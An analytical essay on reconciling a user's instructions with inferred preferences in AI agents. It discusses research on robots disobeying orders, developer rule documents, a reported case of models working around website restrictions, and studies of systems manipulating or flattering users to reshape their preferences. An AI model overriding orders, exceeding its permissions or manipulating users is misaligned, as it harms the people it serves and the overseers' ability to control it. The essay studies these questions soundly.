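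Asking everyone about everything would be expensive, but a designer can survey a small group, learn which kinds of behaviour people stand by, and apply the result to similar users. A booking agent could learn this about one person by asking her after a trip whether she would take the same flight again. It could also give more weight to a ticket she compared with others for an hour than to one she bought in two minutes. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues warn that the more deliberate behaviour may still be biased, and say they know of no formal method for making the correction.

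### What two models do with a conflict

In the lottery experiment, Ellis and Huang compared what an agent predicted from a person's written prompt with what it predicted from the same person's choices. The two predictions differed on 25% of the questions with Claude Opus 4.5 and 28% with GPT-5.4. Ellis and Huang also gave each model the prompt and the choices together. On the questions where the separate predictions had differed, Claude's combined prediction matched the one from the prompt 67% of the time, and GPT-5.4's did so 49% of the time.

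Claude's preference for the prompt probably didn't make it more accurate. Each question had two possible answers, so whenever the predictions differed, exactly one was right. Across all questions, Claude's predictions from choices were about 3.4 percentage points more accurate than its predictions from prompts, so when the two disagreed, the prediction from choices was right about 57% of the time and the prediction from the prompt about 43%. Claude may have picked out the cases where the prediction from the prompt was right, but we can't tell from the overall percentages.

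Ellis and Huang link the difference to training. They write that Anthropic's method explicitly prioritises a user's stated goals, while OpenAI's training on human feedback doesn't do so in the same way. This is a conjecture, because they compared only one model from each company, the models differ in many other ways, and the papers they cite for the two methods date from 2022. Testing it properly would require training the same model both ways.

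The conflict was also mild. A prompt such as "take the safer option" states a preference, so the experiment doesn't show how either model would respond to an explicit prohibition. Ellis and Huang leave for later work cases where a person's words and choices differ because of impatience or a wish to look good.

### An instruction can permit or forbid

Words and actions are both evidence of a person's goals, but an instruction can also change what the agent is allowed to do. Suppose the traveller says "spend at most $300". Even if the agent is 95% sure that she would gladly pay $310 for a nonstop flight, it doesn't have her permission to spend that much. If she then says "$310 is fine", the agent learns very little about her tastes, but it is now allowed to buy the ticket.

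Her old bookings can't count as that permission. They show what she decided for herself each time, and she didn't make them to tell the agent what it could do next.

The deciding factor is whether the person is giving the agent an instruction, which people can do without speaking. Someone who presses a robot's off switch is ordering it to stop. But someone who says "I can't stand long layovers" gives an agent useful information without ordering it to do anything.

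A limit is useful because the person can rely on it without knowing how the agent reasons. If the agent may exceed $300 whenever it is confident enough, the traveller has to check every purchase, and the limit no longer protects her from the agent's mistakes about what she wants. The agent should therefore get her permission before going over $300, and use what it infers only within her limits. For example, it can use her bookings to choose between two tickets under $300, or to decide to ask about a seven-hour stop before buying.

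If she has worded the limit badly, an agent that keeps to "never before 8" will sometimes buy a ticket she likes less than the one it could have inferred she wanted.

### The case for disobeying, and its weak point

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who orders a robot to take an action at each step, and a robot that decides whether to comply. Both want the same outcome, but only the person knows how valuable each outcome is, and the person's orders are sometimes mistaken. The paper compares how well a robot does if it always obeys with how well it does if it treats each order as evidence of what the person wants and takes whatever action looks best given all the evidence so far.

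If the inferring robot's model of the person is correct, it never does worse on average than the obedient one, because it can always obey and disobeys only when it expects to do better. The two robots do equally well only if the person never gives a mistaken order. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the inferring robot eventually gains, but it also learns more slowly because the orders are weaker evidence of what the person wants.

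Suppose the traveller orders one of two tickets, a nonstop or a one-stop, and picks the one she would be happier with 80% of the time. From her history, the agent is 90% sure beforehand that this is the nonstop. She orders the one-stop. The probability that she is right is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} = 0.31$$

and the agent books the nonstop anyway. With these numbers, it would book the nonstop whatever she ordered. Over many such trips, it would be right 90% of the time, and an obedient agent 80%.

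Now suppose she has had a knee operation and often needs to break up a long journey. The agent's model doesn't represent this. The nonstop is now better on only half of her trips, but the agent still calculates 90% and ignores her orders, so it is right 50% of the time. The obedient agent is still right 80% of the time.

Disobeying therefore gains 10 percentage points if the model is sound and loses 30 if it has this fault. Disobeying is better on average only if the agent is more than 75% sure that its model is sound. The agent can't use the 90% figure to judge this, because it calculated that figure with the same model.

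Milli and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations. A robot whose model left out things the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant things obeyed more often than it needed to, but still did better than the one that always obeyed. They concluded that designers should prefer a model that includes too many things to one that includes too few.

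They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders. For each one, it finds the goal that would make that order most probable and checks whether it would have followed the order if it had that goal. With a complete model, it nearly always would have, because almost any sensible order is best for some goal. If it often wouldn't have, its model probably lacks something the person cares about, and it should keep obeying. In simulations, this check improved the results when features were missing and did no harm when none were.

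They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. Even that may allow too much disobedience, because the robot in their model can't ask questions. With the earlier losses of 10 for a wrong ticket and 2 for a question, obeying the order for the one-stop has an expected loss of 6.9, and overriding it has an expected loss of 3.1. If the agent tells her why the nonstop looks better and asks which she wants, the loss is 2, provided she then chooses correctly. So even with a perfect model, the agent should use its inference to question the order before it considers overriding it.

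The model also leaves out permission. It scores only outcomes, so in the model, overruling a person does no harm as long as the robot is right. Milli and colleagues' own example of justified disobedience suggests that permission matters. They say that a self-driving car shouldn't let a child accidentally switch it to manual driving. The car doesn't need to know what the child wants, because the child has no authority to take over. But the car should give way when its owner takes the wheel because it is going too fast in the snow.

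### What developers' documents require

Developers have begun to publish rules for these cases. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., January 2026), which Anthropic uses in training Claude, says the model should interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed.

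The document also tells the model to consider goals that the user hasn't stated. If a user asks it to fix one bug, it should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. It should assume that the user doesn't want to switch to another programming language. If the user asks it to make some tests pass and it can't find a real solution, it should say so rather than write code that passes the tests without solving the problem. It should ask when a request is truly ambiguous, although the document lists needless questions on simple tasks as a fault.

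When the model disagrees with a user's decision about their own affairs, it should generally follow that decision. If the user wants a bug fixed in a way the model disagrees with, it can object but should try to do it the user's way. Under the constitution, the model should also care about the user's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. Reliance on the model is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection, a standard much like the thoughtful self's. The constitution has no formula for weighing wellbeing against the user's right to decide, so the model has to use its judgment in a case like the 6:10 flight at midnight.

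The constitution gives an order to stop a special status. The model shouldn't undermine people with the proper authority who tell it to stop an action, "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". The constitution's reason is that training is imperfect, so the model's values or beliefs may be wrong without the model detecting it.

OpenAI's rules for its models, the Model Spec, mainly cover whose instructions take priority. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a chain of command with OpenAI first, then developers, then users. Most of the guidelines are defaults that developers and users can override. Models should also try to understand the user's goals and clarify uncertain details. *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that when instructions conflict, the model should follow the "letter and spirit" of the one with higher authority. On vague tasks, it should fill in the details while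 carefully controlling side effects in the real world.

This ranking doesn't directly cover conflicts between a user's instructions and their habits. Habits aren't instructions, so presumably they have no rank and can only help the model work out what an instruction means.

*Claude's new constitution* explains that Anthropic, too, wants other training and instructions to respect both the letter and the spirit of its constitution. This is stricter than respecting only one of them. The traveller's agent may not book the 6:10 because her rule is really about sleep and she can nap on the plane. It also shouldn't book an 8:05 from an airport three hours away, which satisfies the wording but would get her up at four.

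Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, which *THE Journal* reported on in September 2026, sets the firmest limits. It puts human control above finishing a task, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft wasn't yet using the draft in training.

Critics worry about how much these documents leave to interpretation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, accepts that a system has to follow implicit requests and the spirit of its rules to work well, but expects this to cause trouble as systems become more capable. A contributor to a LessWrong discussion, *Claude's new constitution*, objects that if developers give a system complicated goals, they can no longer treat its failure to cooperate as a clear warning sign. If an agent's only job is to obey, breaking a $300 limit clearly shows that it has gone wrong, but if it must also judge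 what is good for the traveller, someone has to examine its reasons before reaching that conclusion.

A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its models, in tests and internal use, had sometimes worked around restrictions on real websites when they should have stopped.

### When the system changes the goal

In all these cases, the person's goal changed for reasons unrelated to the system, but a system that talks to someone every day can also change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Suppose the assistant's training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, and it had learned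 that soothing her worries about her health worked better than encouraging her to eat well. She is now content and would say so, but when she made the first request, she would have been horrified by this outcome.

Carroll and colleagues describe such cases with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions, has situations, actions, probabilities for what each action leads to, and one fixed reward function. The dynamic version adds the person's state of mind $\theta$, meaning anything that affects how they judge outcomes, and allows the system's actions to change it:

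$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Each state of mind has its own reward function, $R_\theta$. If no single way of acting is best under all of these functions, the designer has to decide which ones count.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially doesn't want to see them and scores the first showing at −100. That showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each further showing at +100. We assume that doing nothing scores 0. The table shows the total score for showing him conspiracy theories at every step, depending on which version of Bob's scores are used.

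| Number of steps | Bob as he was at the start | Bob as he is at each step | Bob as he is at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | −200 | 0 | +200 |
| 3 | −300 | +100 | +300 |

With two steps, the three rules give different answers. The system should do nothing if it follows Bob's earlier goal, and show him the theories if it follows his later goal. If it follows his current goal at each step, both options are equally good.

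**The later goal** gives the system the most freedom to manipulate. Even with a single step, the system can benefit from changing Bob, because only the changed Bob judges the result. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate answers after reading them. That training can reward flattery or hiding information if it persuades the rater.

Under **the current goal**, Bob's initial objection at least counts, but enough later satisfaction outweighs it. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases where a person has two possible states of mind. If the person's long-run average score would be higher after the change, then the best policy over a long enough period is to change them. Recommendation systems that learn from each click come close to this rule.

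Making the system plan only one step ahead doesn't reliably fix the problem. It would protect Bob, but a short-sighted system may choose clickbait, which gets attention now but makes users trust the system's recommendations less later. A system that planned further ahead would avoid clickbait.

**The earlier goal** gives the answer most people would want for Bob, but only because he wasn't a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences. If he had been, the system following the same rule would try to keep him one, and to draw him back if he began to drift away from those beliefs.

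Following the earlier goal can also turn a person into someone who hates the result. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant serving this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He then dislikes the life, which he scores at −10 per step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still uses his earlier self's scores.

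The scores alone can't show which Bob to trust. If the example involved piano practice instead of conspiracy theories, and a child hated it at first but later loved it, the scores could be the same, yet many parents would side with the later self. To tell the two cases apart, a designer needs a view about which ways of changing someone are legitimate, and the formula doesn't provide one.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, and each either allows influence that people may not want or forbids too much. The most cautious rule lets the system act only if every version of the person it could bring about would consider the result at least as good as that of doing nothing. This leaves only doing nothing in Bob's case, and it would also rule out the piano lessons. The examples are small and assume that the designer already knows how each version of Bob would score everything. Real systems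 would have to estimate this, which makes the choice harder.

The difference between evidence and permission still matters when a person changes an instruction. Suppose the traveller drops her 8 a.m. rule because she has moved house. Her new instruction is good evidence of what she wants, and it permits early flights. If she drops the rule after the agent has shown her tempting early fares every evening for a month, the new instruction is much weaker evidence that early flights suit her. Even the permission is doubtful, as it would be if a salesperson had worn her down. So the agent should record both the change and what it did beforehand.

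### Constructive alignment

Carroll and colleagues leave open which kinds of influence are acceptable. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, take up that question. They argue that people's preferences have several layers, from passing urges to lasting values, that they change over time, and that people partly form them by interacting with tools and other people. A system that interacts with someone for long enough will therefore influence what they want, whether or not its designers intend it. In their view, designers should aim to keep that influence within bounds. The system would still try to improve the person's wellbeing, but under five constraints:

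- *Inner coherence*: it shouldn't set a person's urges, plans and values against each other beyond some tolerated amount.
- *Reflective endorsement*: the person should approve of what happened when looking back from the end.
- *Bounded influence*: it shouldn't move the person's preferences too far or too fast, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline.
- *Epistemic integrity*: it shouldn't make the factual beliefs behind their preferences less accurate.
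- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure it is of what they want, the more it should keep their options open.

Reflective endorsement wouldn't protect Bob, because by the time he looks back he is a conspiracy theorist and approves of the change. Carroll and colleagues found this weakness in judging by the later goal, so the other constraints have to make up for it. Epistemic integrity probably would protect Bob, because the system is giving him false beliefs. But it wouldn't apply if a system used only accurate information to turn a contented person into a compulsive shopper who was glad of the change. Only the limits on inner conflict and on influence could then stop the system.

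The limit on influence has a problem of its own. Kanwal and Tran measure the distance $\Delta_t$ between the person's expected preferences with the system and under the baseline, at each step $t$, and require

$$\sum_t \Delta_t \le B \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max} \text{ at every step}$$

The second condition is supposed to limit the speed of change, but it limits the distance from the baseline, so a system could move someone by the full $\delta_{\max}$ in one step. The first condition adds up the distance at every step, so it counts a lasting change repeatedly. Suppose the total allowance is 5 and an assistant gets someone to like olives a little more, a distance of 0.1. The assistant breaks the limit after 50 steps even if it never influences them again. A designer could fix both problems by limiting how much the distance grows from one step to the next and leaving out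 the sum.

Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran concede that the obvious one, what would have happened without the system, fails when the person is already on a harmful path, such as an addiction. Helping the person off that path would use up the system's allowance, while leaving them alone would use none of it. For teaching, they suggest comparing the system with a human tutor. That is more sensible, but someone has to decide what a good tutor would do, and so which changes count as improvements.

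Kanwal and Tran suggest several ways to measure conflict between layers of preference, but they don't choose one, set the tolerances or test the proposal on any system. They describe it as a starting point and say other constraints might be equally defensible. They think the requirements should grow with a system's influence. An agent that buys the traveller one ticket to Lisbon hardly needs to meet any of them, but an assistant she talks to every day about her health, money and friends might need to meet them all.
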